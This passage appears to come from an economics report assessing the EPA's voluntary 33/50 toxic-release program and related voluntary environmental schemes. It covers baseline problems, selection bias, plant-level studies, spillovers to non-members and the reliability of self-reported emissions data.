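The chemicals in the program included solvents such as toluene and metals such as lead and mercury. The program aimed for national cuts of 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, measured from 1988. In March 1991, the EPA sent its first invitations to large emitters it called the "top 600", although mergers and better mailing lists brought the number down to 509. It wrote to about 4,500 more in July and another 2,500 over the next three years.

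The EPA's final record of the program (1999) reports that 64 percent of the first group and less than 14 percent of the smaller companies joined, for a total of 1,294 participants. Each company chose its own goal and deadline. In a statement quoted by Innes and Sam (2008), the EPA promised neither extra scrutiny for refusing nor leniency for joining.

Plants released or transferred 1,496 million pounds of the 17 chemicals in 1988. The total was 40 percent below that level in 1992, well past the first target, 50 percent below it in 1994, and 55 percent below it in 1995. The EPA could compare results with a numerical pledge for 779 companies, and 593 of them met or exceeded their pledges. The other 186 released 1 percent more in 1995 than in 1990.

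### Why meeting the targets proves little

The EPA measured progress from 1988 because it had no later figures when it designed the program. Releases fell by 15 percent over the next two years, so 28 percent of the total cut between 1988 and 1995 came before the first invitation to join. GAO's *Toxic Substances*, a 1994 report by Congress's audit office, put the share at 40 percent. Its share was higher because the EPA's figures at that point showed a total cut of only 40 percent. The report also traced 26 percent of the reductions to companies outside the program.

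The pledges have the same problem, because they were measured from 1988 levels. A company could therefore meet part or all of its pledge with cuts it had made before it heard of the program. The 779 companies promised to cut 370 million pounds, and by 1990 they had already cut 164 million, or 44 percent of that amount.

The largest fall in any single year, 249 million pounds, came in 1991, the program's first year, although most companies did not receive their invitations until July. A company can sometimes switch solvents quickly, but new equipment takes months to order and install, so some of that fall probably came from decisions companies had made before the EPA wrote to them.

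Government rules were also pushing releases down. Two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, damage the ozone layer. To comply with the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, the United States banned their production from 1996. Releases of the two fell by 86 percent between 1990 and 1995, while releases of the other 15 fell by 40 percent. The two accounted for over a quarter of the total reduction in those years. The EPA points out that the other 15 reached the 50 percent target, but that reduction is also measured from 1988, before the program began.

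In 1990 Congress classified the targeted chemicals as hazardous air pollutants, so companies could expect technology standards for those chemicals. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna 2008), an early draft of a study published in 2012, suggests that some companies made cuts early because they expected these standards. About three-quarters of the 1988 releases went into the air, so the standards affected most of what the program measured.

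The publication of the register's data from 1989 put further pressure on companies. *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, an article from the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that firms featured prominently in an advertisement about large polluters immediately approached the EPA and pledged to improve.

The EPA also compares the 17 chemicals with the rest of the register. This allows for some of the reductions already under way, since publicity affected all the chemicals. Between 1990 and 1995, releases of the 17 fell by 47 percent and releases of the others by 25 percent. Leaving out the two ozone-depleting chemicals narrows the gap from 22 percentage points to 15. The program may explain the remaining gap, but so may the coming air standards or the EPA's choice of chemicals that companies already knew how to reduce.

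### The participants' earlier lead

Participants cut their releases faster than non-participants did, but they were already doing so before the program began. The table converts the EPA's totals for the two groups into average yearly reductions.

| | 1988–1990 (before) | 1990–1995 (during) | 1995–1996 (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10.8% | 14.6% | 10.4% |
| Non-participants | 3.6% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
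| Participants' lead | 7.2 points | 6.1 points | −0.6 points |

Over all the program years, participants cut their releases by 54.6 percent and non-participants by 35.8 percent. An evaluator who credits the program with the 19-point difference assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage, which they had not done in the two years before. If participants had instead kept their earlier lead over non-participants, they would have cut 56.5 percent without the program, slightly more than they actually did. The estimated effect is therefore either large or zero, depending on what the evaluator assumes about the earlier trend.

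Neither assumption is obviously right. Companies tend to make their cheapest cuts first, so the participants' lead might have shrunk on its own. If so, the program may have helped to maintain it. The lead did disappear in the first year without the program, which fits that explanation, but one year is weak evidence, and so is a two-year baseline. The totals also mostly reflect the largest plants' results. Economists have therefore turned to data on individual companies and plants.

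### Studies of companies

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases in 1991–1993. To correct for which companies chose to join, they estimated each company's probability of joining from its characteristics and used that probability to estimate the effect on releases. They also found that companies had strong incentives to join, for public recognition and to avoid the costs of legal liability and regulatory compliance. Joining raised companies' expected long-run profits but lowered their current return on investment, which fits the idea that participants spent money on real changes.

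In 2007, Vidovic and Khanna challenged this result in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (This is Neha Khanna, not Madhu Khanna, who wrote with Damon and with Bi.) Their study covered companies in more industries, from 1991 to 1995. According to Bi and Khanna's draft, Vidovic and Khanna found that the effect vanished once they accounted for cuts made before the program and gave each year its own constant.

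Year constants matter because releases were falling almost everywhere. Suppose every company cuts its releases by 10 percent a year and joining changes nothing. If companies join gradually, the observations on participants come mostly from later years, when everyone's releases are lower. A regression without year constants would attribute that difference to the program. Year constants prevent this error by comparing participants only with other companies in the same year.

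Earlier cuts matter because they help show which companies were already changing. A company that began replacing a solvent in 1989 might finish in 1993 whether or not it signed a pledge in 1991. Vidovic and Khanna report that participating companies had made larger cuts than other companies between 1988 and 1990.

These corrections do not fully explain the disagreement, because the two studies also covered different industries and years. Bi and Khanna's draft notes that Innes and Sam made such corrections, for year and industry, and still found a significant reduction.

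In *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (2006), Gamper-Rabindran left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and compared plants' releases of the other 15 before and after the program. She found significant reductions in some industries but not in others, and the results also differed between releases to air, water and land. In a draft paper, Bi and Khanna treat these mixed results as evidence that the program worked in some sectors, while Vidovic and Khanna list the study among those that found the program ineffective.

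Gamper-Rabindran also raised the possibility that companies had reduced their reported releases by recycling more. The program's totals left out chemicals that plants sent elsewhere to be recycled or burned for energy. A plant that had been sending 10,000 pounds of solvent a year to a treatment works could send it to a recycler instead and report a cut of 10,000 pounds, while using as much solvent as before. Recycling may well be better than treatment, but the EPA had wanted companies to produce less waste.

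### Which plants had joined

The EPA counted a company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part, so the studies of companies combined plants that had joined with plants that had not. Gamper-Rabindran used data on plants, but she had no record of which ones had joined, so she assumed that all of a participating company's plants had joined.

Hampshire Research, which held the program's participation records, also had a list of the plants that had made their own commitments. In the data for Bi and Khanna's draft, participating companies owned 5,832 plants, of which only 1,033, or 17.7 percent, had committed. Vidovic and Khanna give a similar count for the EPA's full data, in which 1,060 of 6,811 plants had committed.

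Counting the other plants as participants dilutes the estimated effect. Suppose that the program led each committed plant to cut its releases by 20 percent and changed nothing at the others, and that all plants are the same size. A study that counts all 5,832 plants as participants would then find an average effect of

**0.177 × 20% ≈ 3.5%**

Releases vary a good deal from year to year, so a study that could easily detect an effect of 20 percent might miss one of 3.5 percent. It would then report no significant effect, even though the program had worked well at the plants that took part.

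In studies that use company totals, the dilution is smaller if the committed plants produce a large share of their companies' releases. In Vidovic and Khanna's sample, the average committed plant produced 34 percent of its company's releases of the targeted chemicals, compared with 7 percent for the average uncommitted plant. A 20 percent cut at a plant with a 34 percent share would lower its company's total by about 7 percent.

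Whether counting every plant is a mistake also depends on what the researcher wants to know. The EPA invited companies, not plants, and a company could keep its pledge by making cuts at any of its plants. In the example, 3.5 percent correctly measures how much a company's joining changed its average plant, but not what happened at the plants that committed. However, if a company's pledge also led to cuts at its other plants, counting only the committed plants and comparing them with the rest would make the program look less effective than it was.

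### Studies of plants

Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, identified participants by the commitments of individual plants, using data from 1988 to 1995. They found that participating plants reduced their releases at a significantly higher rate than other plants. The effect was smaller when they measured participation by company, as the dilution argument predicts.

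The studies still had to correct for which plants joined. McGuire, Hoang and Prakash (2017), in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution*, report that Bi and Khanna used an instrument based on whether a plant's parent company was among the first 600 that the EPA invited. The argument for this instrument is that the EPA invited companies, so it did not choose them for anything particular to one plant. But the EPA chose companies with large releases, which may have had more cheap cuts to make and faced more public pressure to make them. The instrument could therefore be related to a plant's cuts even if joining had no effect. McGuire and colleagues used the same instrument but controlled for the parent company's releases in 1990, which deals with part of this problem.

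Vidovic and Khanna reached the opposite conclusion in a study completed in 2011 and published in 2012. They compared plants only within companies that had joined. Their main sample has 2,034 plants belonging to 197 publicly owned companies, and 126 of those plants had committed. They chose this comparison because the EPA publicly recognized companies, so a plant that committed shared the credit with its sister plants and earned no reward of its own. The comparison therefore tests whether a commitment changes behavior without any reward or penalty attached.

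Between 1991 and 1995, the committed plants cut their releases by 46.3 percent and the uncommitted plants by 42.8 percent. Vidovic and Khanna estimated how likely each company was to join and each of its plants to commit, and used the predicted probability as an instrument for a plant's commitment. Their equation for releases also includes the previous year's releases and a constant for each year. In two of their three main models, the effect of committing was not statistically significant. They conclude that the plants would have made these cuts without the program.

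Their estimates do not support a conclusion this strong. The table shows the estimates converted from logarithms to percentages, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Model | Estimated effect of committing | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without enforcement data | −43% | −75% to +29% |
| Controlling for enforcement actions | −41% | −73% to +28% |
| Controlling for inspections | −57% | −81% to −1% |

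Each estimate is a large reduction, and the one in the bottom row is statistically significant. The first two models find no significant effect, but their intervals are wide enough to include both a cut in releases of more than half and an increase of a quarter, so they are not evidence that the program had no effect. There is also reason to doubt the estimates of 40 percent or more, because in the raw data committed plants cut their releases by only 3.5 percentage points more than the other plants.

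Weak instruments probably explain much of this imprecision. Vidovic and Khanna predicted whether a plant would commit from three facts that they left out of the equation for releases: whether its company was in the first group invited, how much its releases had changed between 1988 and 1990, and its share of the company's releases. In the main sample, only the plant's share helped to predict commitment, and only at the lenient 10 percent significance level. The change in releases before the program is also a questionable instrument. Using it assumes that a plant's earlier cuts affected its later releases only through the decision to commit and the level that releases had already reached. A plant partway through replacing its solvents would violate that assumption.

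Every plant in the main sample also belonged to a participating company. If a company's pledge led it to make cuts at all its plants, committed and uncommitted plants would improve together. The year constants would absorb this shared improvement, and Vidovic and Khanna interpret those constants as a decline unrelated to the program. Their comparison can therefore measure only what a plant's own commitment added to the effect of its company's pledge.

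Vidovic and Khanna also tried a larger sample that, like Bi and Khanna's, included plants whether or not their parent company had joined. The 792 committed plants in it cut their releases by 50.9 percent, and the 7,791 others cut theirs by 38.6 percent. After correcting for which plants committed, they again found no significant effect. When they used the estimation method from an earlier version of Bi and Khanna's study, they found that committed plants had higher releases than the others, though the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level.

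Differences in the data therefore also contribute to the disagreement between the two teams, and may matter as much as how they defined a participant or which estimation method they chose. Vidovic and Khanna's sample is larger but has nearly a quarter fewer committed plants than the one in Bi and Khanna's draft. If a result changes sign between two samples from the same register, neither team's estimate is reliable.

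### After the program ended

The EPA closed the program in 1995, so participants could no longer expect public recognition for further cuts. But a company that had already changed a production process or installed a treatment unit had little reason to undo the work.

Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, followed about 20,000 plants until 2013. They used difference-in-differences with fixed effects for each plant and weighted releases by toxicity. They also controlled for membership in Responsible Care, because 33/50 participants were more likely to belong to it. They estimate that participation reduced releases of the targeted chemicals, compared with 1988–1990, by 25 percent in 1991–1995, 33 percent in 1996–2004 and 28 percent in 2005–2013.

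These three figures use the same baseline, and the differences between them are not statistically significant. They suggest that participants kept the advantage they had gained by 1995 without clearly adding to it, not that they made a further cut of about 30 percent after the program ended. The EPA's totals for 1996 are consistent with this, since participants and non-participants cut their releases at about the same rate that year.

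Hoang and colleagues plotted the two groups' average releases for 1988–1990 and judged that they had been on parallel paths. But in the EPA's totals for the same years, participating companies were cutting releases three times as fast as the others. These findings can both be true because Hoang and colleagues averaged logarithms, which gives a small plant as much weight as a large one, and counted plants rather than companies as participants. Still, three years is a short period for judging whether the two groups would have stayed parallel for the next twenty-three without the program.

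Their results for other chemicals give more reason for doubt. For chemicals the program did not target, they estimate reductions of 10 percent in 1991–1995, 26 percent in 1996–2004 and 58 percent in 2005–2013. They suggest that participants applied what they had learned to these chemicals, which could explain a modest effect in the early years. But it does not easily explain why a program that ended in 1995 would have reduced untargeted chemicals twice as much as targeted ones a decade or more later. A simpler explanation is that the plants that joined differed from the rest in ways that kept widening the gap between them. In that case, selection bias may also account for part of the estimate for the targeted chemicals.

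When Hoang and colleagues used the first 600 invitations as an instrument, their estimate of the reduction rose to 66 percent during the program and more than 90 percent afterwards. If the effect was 90 percent, participants would have released ten times as much without the program. Participating companies' total releases in 1996 were about a third of their 1988 level, so applying that effect to the total implies that, without the program, their releases would have more than tripled between 1988 and 1996.

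The instrument is the likely source of the problem. Hoang and colleagues defended it on the grounds that the EPA had chosen the first companies for their rank in *Fortune* magazine, not for their emissions. According to the EPA's final record and a press release from the program's first phase, the agency chose the companies with the largest releases. The same three researchers, publishing as McGuire and colleagues, accepted this a year later. A third method, which allowed each year's releases to depend on the previous year's, gave much smaller estimates of the reductions but failed a test of its instruments.

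Other studies of the years just after 1995 also disagree. Bi and Khanna's draft reports that Innes and Sam found significant reductions in 1996–1998, while McGuire and colleagues say that Bi and Khanna's published study found no effect in the first two years.

McGuire and colleagues also asked how participants had reduced their releases, using data on about 12,000 plants. A plant can prevent waste at the source. For example, the manufacturer Eaton decided to replace solvent-based paints with a powder coating. A plant can also recycle waste, burn it for energy or treat it. Of these four methods, the EPA ranks prevention first and treatment last. The table shows McGuire and colleagues' estimates, in percentage points, of how much participation changed the probability that a plant used each method for the targeted chemicals.

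| Method | 1991–1995 | 1996–2004 | 2005–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention at the source | +9 | −5 | −4 (not significant) |
| Recycling | +13 | +8 | +20 |
| Burning for energy | +10 | +4 (not significant) | 0 (not significant) |
| Treatment | +35 | +31 | +24 |

The program had its largest and most consistent effect on treatment, the method that the EPA liked least, and the increase in prevention did not outlast the program. Treatment is a plausible way for a temporary program to have a lasting effect, since a treatment unit keeps working after the publicity stops. The fall in newly reported prevention measures does not mean that participants abandoned the earlier ones, because a plant that changed a process in 1993 may still benefit from it in 2000 without reporting a new measure.

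These estimates have no baseline, however, because the EPA did not publish data on prevention, recycling and treatment for the years before the program. McGuire and colleagues therefore could not check whether participants already treated more of their waste than other plants did. They also counted all the plants of a participating company as participants, partly to capture any effect of membership on the company's other plants.

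The following table compares the estimates of the program's effect on releases, in order of publication.

| Study | Sample | Who counts as a participant | Result for the targeted chemicals | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon (1999) | Chemical companies, 1991–1993 | Companies | Significant reduction | May include cuts already under way |
| Gamper-Rabindran (2006) | Plants, 15 of the 17 chemicals | Every plant of a participating company | Reductions in some industries only | Uncommitted plants dilute the effect |
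| Vidovic and Khanna (2007) | Companies in several industries, 1991–1995 | Companies | Effect vanishes after allowing for earlier cuts and year | Uncommitted plants dilute the effect |
| Bi and Khanna (2012) | Plants, 1988–1995 | Committed plants | Significantly faster reduction | The first invitations went to the largest emitters |
| Vidovic and Khanna (2012) | 2,034 plants of 197 participating companies, 1991–1995 | Committed plants | Not significant in two of three main models | Very imprecise, and uncommitted plants may have responded too |
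| Hoang and colleagues (2016) | About 20,000 plants, 1988–2013 | Participating plants | 25% reduction, lasting until 2013 | Untargeted chemicals eventually show a larger effect |

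## Accounting for effects on firms that did not join

Comparing members with non-members can mislead if the program also changed what non-members did. A non-member may copy a member's new process, cut its emissions because it expects a law, or do less to cut them because the program has made a law less likely. Economists call such effects spillovers, and correcting for which firms join does not remove them.

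### What the comparison measures

Take the counterfactual to be the same industry without the program. If there is no selection bias, then

**estimated effect = effect on members − effect on non-members**

If the program leads both members and non-members to cut their emissions by 20 percent, comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of zero (20 − 20), although the industry emits 20 percent less than it would have without the program. Better data would not distinguish this program from one that changed nothing, because the estimate would be zero for both.

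The effect on the whole industry is the average of the two groups' effects, weighted by their shares of emissions. That average can be rewritten as

**effect on the industry = members' share × estimated effect + effect on non-members**

Suppose members produce 60 percent of emissions, roughly the share that participants in the 33/50 program produced in 1990, and a study finds that they cut emissions by 10 percentage points more than non-members. The other figures in the table are invented.

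| Effect on non-members | Effect on members | Estimated effect | Effect on the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% cut | 30% cut | 10 points | 26% cut |
| None | 10% cut | 10 points | 6% cut |
| 10% increase | None | 10 points | 4% increase |

The same estimate could come from a program that cut the industry's emissions by a quarter or from one that raised them. An evaluator needs separate evidence about non-members to tell which happened.

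### Know-how that spreads

If know-how spreads from members to other firms, as Lyon and Maxwell suggest, members should do better than other firms in the early years, because they get the help first, and then lose that advantage as others copy them. Griffiths and colleagues looked for this pattern in Ohio's Tox-Minus program by estimating a separate effect for each year, and found no sign that participants did better early on. But the data included only 48 participants, so they could easily have missed a modest advantage.

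Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, compared places instead of firms. They studied state programs that encouraged plants to create less waste in the first place. Some states offered technical advice, seminars or grants, while others charged plants a fee for filing toxic release reports or fined them for not filing. No program required a plant to pollute less. Twenty-seven states had adopted such a program before 1990, and 48 had by May 1991.

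Bui and Kapon counted every plant in a state as covered from the year the state adopted its program, whether or not the plant asked for help. Plants don't decide when their state adopts a program, so the estimate avoids the bias that arises when firms choose to join. It also includes the effect of any know-how that passes between plants in the same state, which a comparison of members with non-members would subtract. The estimate could still be biased if states adopted programs when their plants were changing for other reasons.

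One study of 6,486 manufacturing plants that reported to the Toxics Release Inventory every year from 1988 to 2003 estimates that a state program reduced the average plant's releases by 11 to 15 percent. The effect disappeared when the researchers set each state's adoption date a year or more too early, which counts against the possibility that releases were already falling faster in those states.

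To measure spillovers between states, Bui and Kapon calculated, for each plant, the share of its industry's out-of-state plants that were in states offering advice or seminars. When that share rose by 10 percentage points, the plant's total releases fell by about 10 percent, roughly as much as they fell after its own state adopted a program. Programs in neighboring states, measured in a similar way, had a much weaker effect, so know-how seems to spread more within industries than between neighbors. In states that adopted after 1990, the state's own program had no significant effect, but the industry spillover was nearly twice as large as in the early states. Bui and Kapon suggest that plants in the late states had already learned from plants elsewhere.

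These spillover estimates are large enough to raise doubts. For chemicals outside the Clean Air Act, they imply that a plant's releases would initially fall by 87 percent if the share went from zero to one. Average releases of those chemicals fell by only 20 percent over the whole period, although that average mostly reflects the largest plants. The equation also includes a constant for each industry and one for each year, but not a separate one for each combination of industry and year. If an industry concentrated in the early states was shrinking or changing its technology for unrelated reasons, the resulting fall in releases could appear in the estimates as a spillover.

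The estimates for the states' own programs have a weak baseline. For states that adopted programs before 1990, where the estimated effect is largest, the data include at most one year before adoption, and only for 1,692 of about 3,900 plants. In the 11 states that set reduction targets, total releases appeared to rise after adoption. Bui and Kapon find this difficult to explain, but the rise disappeared when they left out chemicals regulated under the Clean Air Act.

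A program can also reduce the spread of know-how. Griffiths and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Carrión-Flores, Innes and Sam, which found that industries with higher participation in 33/50 later applied for fewer patents. If participants put their effort into quick pollution cuts instead of new technology, other firms had less to copy.

### A threat that moves every firm

Firms may cut pollution because they expect a law, and a voluntary program can change that expectation for a whole industry. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models how firms can use voluntary cuts to pre-empt a law. Firms first decide how much to cut, and consumers then decide whether to organize and lobby for stricter rules. If consumers do, firms lobby against the rules, and the strictness of the law depends on how much each side spends.

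Lobbying costs consumers time and money, so they may accept voluntary cuts that are worth less to them than a law. Suppose a law would be worth 50 to consumers and cost them 15 to obtain. In this simplified version of the model, voluntary cuts worth 35 are enough to keep them from lobbying. Firms then make smaller cuts than the law would have required, and save their own lobbying costs. If organizing becomes cheaper for consumers, firms have to offer larger cuts, and beyond some point they may prefer to fight the law. Each firm would prefer that the others make the cuts, so firms can pre-empt a law more often if they coordinate, for instance through a trade association.

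Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, consumers gain when firms pre-empt a law by cutting pollution voluntarily. After the cuts, lobbying would get consumers a stricter overall standard, at lower cost, than it would have before. If consumers still choose not to lobby, they must be better off than if firms had made no cuts and consumers had fought for a law. The proof requires that neither side's lobbying greatly changes how well the other side's works, and it counts consumers' savings on lobbying as a benefit. Pollution may still be higher than it would have been under the law.

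To test whether the threat of regulation affects pollution, Maxwell and colleagues compared states from 1987 to 1992. They used membership in two conservation groups, relative to population, to measure how easily citizens could press for regulation. States with higher membership released less of the 17 chemicals covered by 33/50 for each dollar of industrial shipments. This could reflect a threat of regulation, but people who join conservation groups may also live in states with cleaner industries. Maxwell and colleagues allowed for this by predicting membership from factors such as education and voting, but these may also be related to the kind of industry a state has.

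They also suggest that 33/50 signaled a threat of federal rules, because releases of its 17 chemicals fell by 42 percent between 1991 and 1994, while releases of other chemicals fell by 22 percent. But they treat the 17 chemicals as unregulated, and companies already expected air standards that could explain the difference just as well.

Better evidence comes from the metal-finishing industry. According to Griffiths and colleagues, a 2009 study by Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton found that the threat of regulation helped explain cuts by both participants and non-participants in the industry's voluntary program. If the threat would have existed without the program, the cuts it caused are part of the counterfactual, and a comparison with non-members correctly subtracts them, but if the program created the threat, the comparison subtracts part of the program's own effect.

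### The letter from Ohio

Plants may have seen the Tox-Minus program itself as a threat. The state sent letters to 100 plants, giving them a month to join. Forty-four did, as did nine plants that had received no letter. Because some invited plants declined and some uninvited plants joined, Griffiths and colleagues could estimate the effect of the letter separately from the effect of joining. Comparing invited plants that joined with those that declined would have missed any effect of the letter, since both groups received it.

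In the preferred model, the letter reduced a plant's air emissions by about 708,000 pounds a year, whether or not the plant joined. Joining without a letter reduced them by about 579,000 pounds, but that estimate is based on only seven plants.

The letter's effect appeared only when emissions were measured in pounds, though. It was close to zero when they were measured in logarithms, which capture proportional changes. The state had invited the largest emitters, and a large plant cuts more pounds than a small one even if both cut by the same percentage.

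Another explanation, from Griffiths and colleagues, is that invited plants that declined to join had set no percentage goals and simply tried to lower their totals. That is possible, but the difference in size could produce the same result even if the letter had no effect. Their matching does not rule this out, because they matched participants with non-participants, not invited plants with uninvited ones. They considered comparing plants just above and just below the invitation cutoff, which would have been more convincing, but they found too few such plants and could not reproduce the state's list from its stated criteria.

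### Whether regulators rewarded participants

Regulators can also affect non-members by treating them differently from members. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tested whether companies joined 33/50 to get easier treatment and whether they got it. The EPA had said it would not offer any. Using data on 319 manufacturing companies with 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995, they estimated separate equations for joining, for toxicity-weighted releases, and for inspections and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act.

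Companies that had recently faced an enforcement action, in 1989 or 1990, were about 12 percentage points more likely to join, in a sample where half joined. Companies were also more likely to join if they were inspected more often or had plants in states with higher Sierra Club membership. There is weaker evidence that companies joined because their industry faced consumer boycotts. Companies that sold directly to consumers were not significantly more likely to join, which counts against the idea that participants were trying to attract green customers.

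Innes and Sam also found no evidence that companies joined to take credit for earlier cuts. In their sample, participants had cut their releases by 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, and non-participants by 35.5 percent. The EPA's national totals show the opposite pattern, so this result may not hold for the program as a whole.

They estimate that by 1995 joining had reduced participants' releases by more than 45 percent of their 1990 level, compared with less than 19 percent in Khanna and Damon's study. Between 70 and 85 percent of the effect came in 1992, the first full year after the invitations. To correct for which companies chose to join, they rely partly on past enforcement. A company that regulators had recently penalized might have made quick cuts without the program, so some of the early effect may be selection bias.

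Regulators also seem to have treated participants more leniently. By 1995, joining had reduced inspections of a company's plants by 26 or 37 percent, depending on the model, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44 percent. The raw figures are less clear, because the average number of inspections per plant rose by the same amount for participants and non-participants. Innes and Sam argue that inspections of participants should have risen more, because participants were larger and regulators were increasingly inspecting large companies. This is plausible, but the finding then depends on how well the model adjusts for company size.

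These estimates are also differences between two groups, so they could mean that regulators were more lenient with participants, paid more attention to companies that declined, or both. The share of participants' plants inspected in a given year fell from 32 percent before the program to 30 percent during it, while the share for non-participants rose from 25 to 28 percent. If the additional inspections led non-participants to cut their releases, comparing the groups would understate the program's effect. But Innes and Sam found no significant link between a company's inspections and its releases the next year, so their data give little support to this kind of spillover.

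### A shared reputation

Chemical companies partly share a reputation, as Dow Canada's survey suggested, so the whole industry often suffers when one firm fails to regulate itself (Lenox 2004). A code that prevented such failures would also benefit non-members. Nash makes a similar point about trade associations, whose lobbying can help firms that never joined. If firms can enjoy these benefits without contributing, members have a reason to leave and the program may collapse, a problem Lenox (2006) examines in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*.

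The effect of a shared reputation on pollution is harder to determine. If members improve the industry's image, non-members face less public pressure and may let their emissions rise, which would make the program look better than it was when the two groups are compared. If members behave badly despite their code, they may draw attention to every chemical company, and non-members may clean up in response. The comparison would then make the program look worse, because it would subtract an improvement that members' misconduct had caused.

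Researchers can use share prices to test whether companies share a reputation. If an accident at one chemical company lowers the share prices of others, investors regard the companies as linked. If these drops became smaller after the industry adopted Responsible Care, the code may have weakened that link. But share prices would not show whether any company polluted less.

### Whether null results understate the programs

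Bui and Kapon argue that ignoring spillovers can lead researchers to seriously underestimate the effects of voluntary programs, and that this may help explain why studies disagree. King and Lenox's industry-wide test seems to fit this argument, since non-members sped up their emissions cuts more than members did after Responsible Care began. But the TRI data were first published four months before the industry adopted the code, and their publication could also have caused the speed-up.

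Supporters of a program need to show that non-members improved because of it, since an estimate of zero is not itself evidence of spillovers. For example, if know-how spread, non-members with close ties to members should have improved more than those without. Bui and Kapon's measure of industry spillovers is an attempt at such a test, but it concerns state programs that mainly offered help, so its results may not carry over to an industry code or a pledge.

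The spillovers would also have to be large. They would have to help non-members as much as the program helped members to turn a real benefit into an estimate of zero, and even more to explain a finding that members did worse. Know-how is unlikely to help non-members that much, because members receive it first. A threat could, if it worried firms outside the program more than those inside.

Spillovers can also hide harm. Suppose a program's only effect is to delay for five years a law that would make every firm cut its emissions by 30 percent. The delay affects members and non-members equally, so comparing them again gives an estimate of zero, which this time makes the program look better than it was. The delay could also weaken the program itself by removing a reason for members to keep their promises. Andrew King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*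 that effective programs use pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

To show that a program delayed a law, a researcher would have to know what legislators would have done without the program. Responsible Care did not prevent Congress from legislating on chemical accidents. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, observe that Responsible Care's code has much in common with the planning requirements that Congress later added to the Clean Air Act. The industry may have anticipated the law, or the code may have made the law easier to write. In either case, Congress might still have acted sooner or more strictly if the industry had done nothing.

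## Choosing an outcome that members cannot shape

Correcting for who joins, for earlier trends and for spillovers helps only if the outcome is informative. If members can improve a recorded figure without changing what they do, even a perfect comparison will count a change in paperwork as an effect of the program. The conclusion can also depend on which outcome is chosen. Studies of Responsible Care found no reduction in members' pollution, but a study of accidents over the same years estimated that the program prevented about two-thirds of the accidents members would otherwise have had.

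### What a usable outcome needs

A usable outcome meets four requirements:

- It exists for both members and non-members, so that an evaluator can compare them.
- It goes back to before the program, so that an evaluator can see which firms were already changing.
- It does not depend on members' goodwill. Members cannot choose whether to report, what to include or which year to count from.
- It tracks the harm that the program is supposed to reduce.

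The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) largely meets the first two requirements, though its reporting threshold is a weakness. A plant that cuts its use of a chemical to just below the threshold can stop reporting, and its releases may then seem to have fallen to zero.

The TRI is weaker on independence, because plants have to report but calculate the figures themselves. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with concentrations at EPA pollution monitors and found that large reported drops did not always show up at the monitors. A mismatch does not prove that a plant misreported, since monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from firms too small to report. Still, a large drop in reported emissions is not proof that air pollution fell by as much.

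Researchers have also looked for signs of invented numbers. In many large sets of figures, the first digits follow Benford's law, under which the share of numbers starting with the digit d is

**log₁₀(1 + 1/d)**

In data that follow Benford's law, about 30 percent of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9, whereas people who make up numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied the law to plants' reports on lead and concluded that they had become more accurate. Release and disposal data from the register as a whole also fit the law, which is evidence against widespread manipulation. However, the test would not detect uniform underreporting. If every plant reported exactly 80 percent of its true releases, the first digits would still follow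 the law.

More accurate reporting can mislead an evaluator. Suppose a plant has been reporting a cautious estimate of 100 tons. It joins a program, measures its releases properly for the first time, and finds that they are 80 tons. The TRI then shows a 20 percent cut, although the plant's actual releases have not changed. Linda Bui raised this problem at a workshop recorded in the EPA's *Benefits of Environmental Information Disclosure* (2011). She noted that plants' estimation methods had changed over the years and that the employees doing the reporting changed often. She asked whether state programs had altered what plants released or only what they reported. Another economist at the workshop, Ann Wolverton, pointed to Bui's finding that reported releases seemed to rise where states charged plants a filing fee. A fee gives a plant no reason to pollute more, so fuller reporting may explain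 the rise.

The TRI is an incomplete measure of harm. Even with toxicity weights, a plant's total does not show how many people breathed the releases. A plant can also shift waste from one disposal route to another. Routine releases are also a poor guide to the risk of another disaster like Bhopal.

### Utilities that reported cuts while their emissions rose

Under a 1992 law, the US Department of Energy ran a voluntary register where companies could record their cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, studied the electric utilities that used it. Utilities also have to report their fuel use to a federal regulator, so Kim and Lyon could estimate actual emissions for both participants and non-participants.

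Participants reported reductions, but their emissions rose while non-participants' emissions fell. According to *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), a University of Michigan press release about an earlier version of the study, 323 of the 550 reports from an eight-year period, or 59 percent, came with an actual increase in emissions.

Lyon said in the release that the companies were not lying but were taking advantage of lax rules. A company could report on the whole business or only on selected projects. It could measure its cuts against any year between 1987 and 1990, an average of those years, or a hypothetical level that emissions would otherwise have reached. For example, a utility's emissions might grow from 10 million tons to 11 million because its customers use more electricity. If it also saved 200,000 tons by improving one power station, it could truthfully report a cut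 of 200,000 tons. A company that chooses a hypothetical level supplies its own estimate of the counterfactual, and it has an incentive to make that estimate high.

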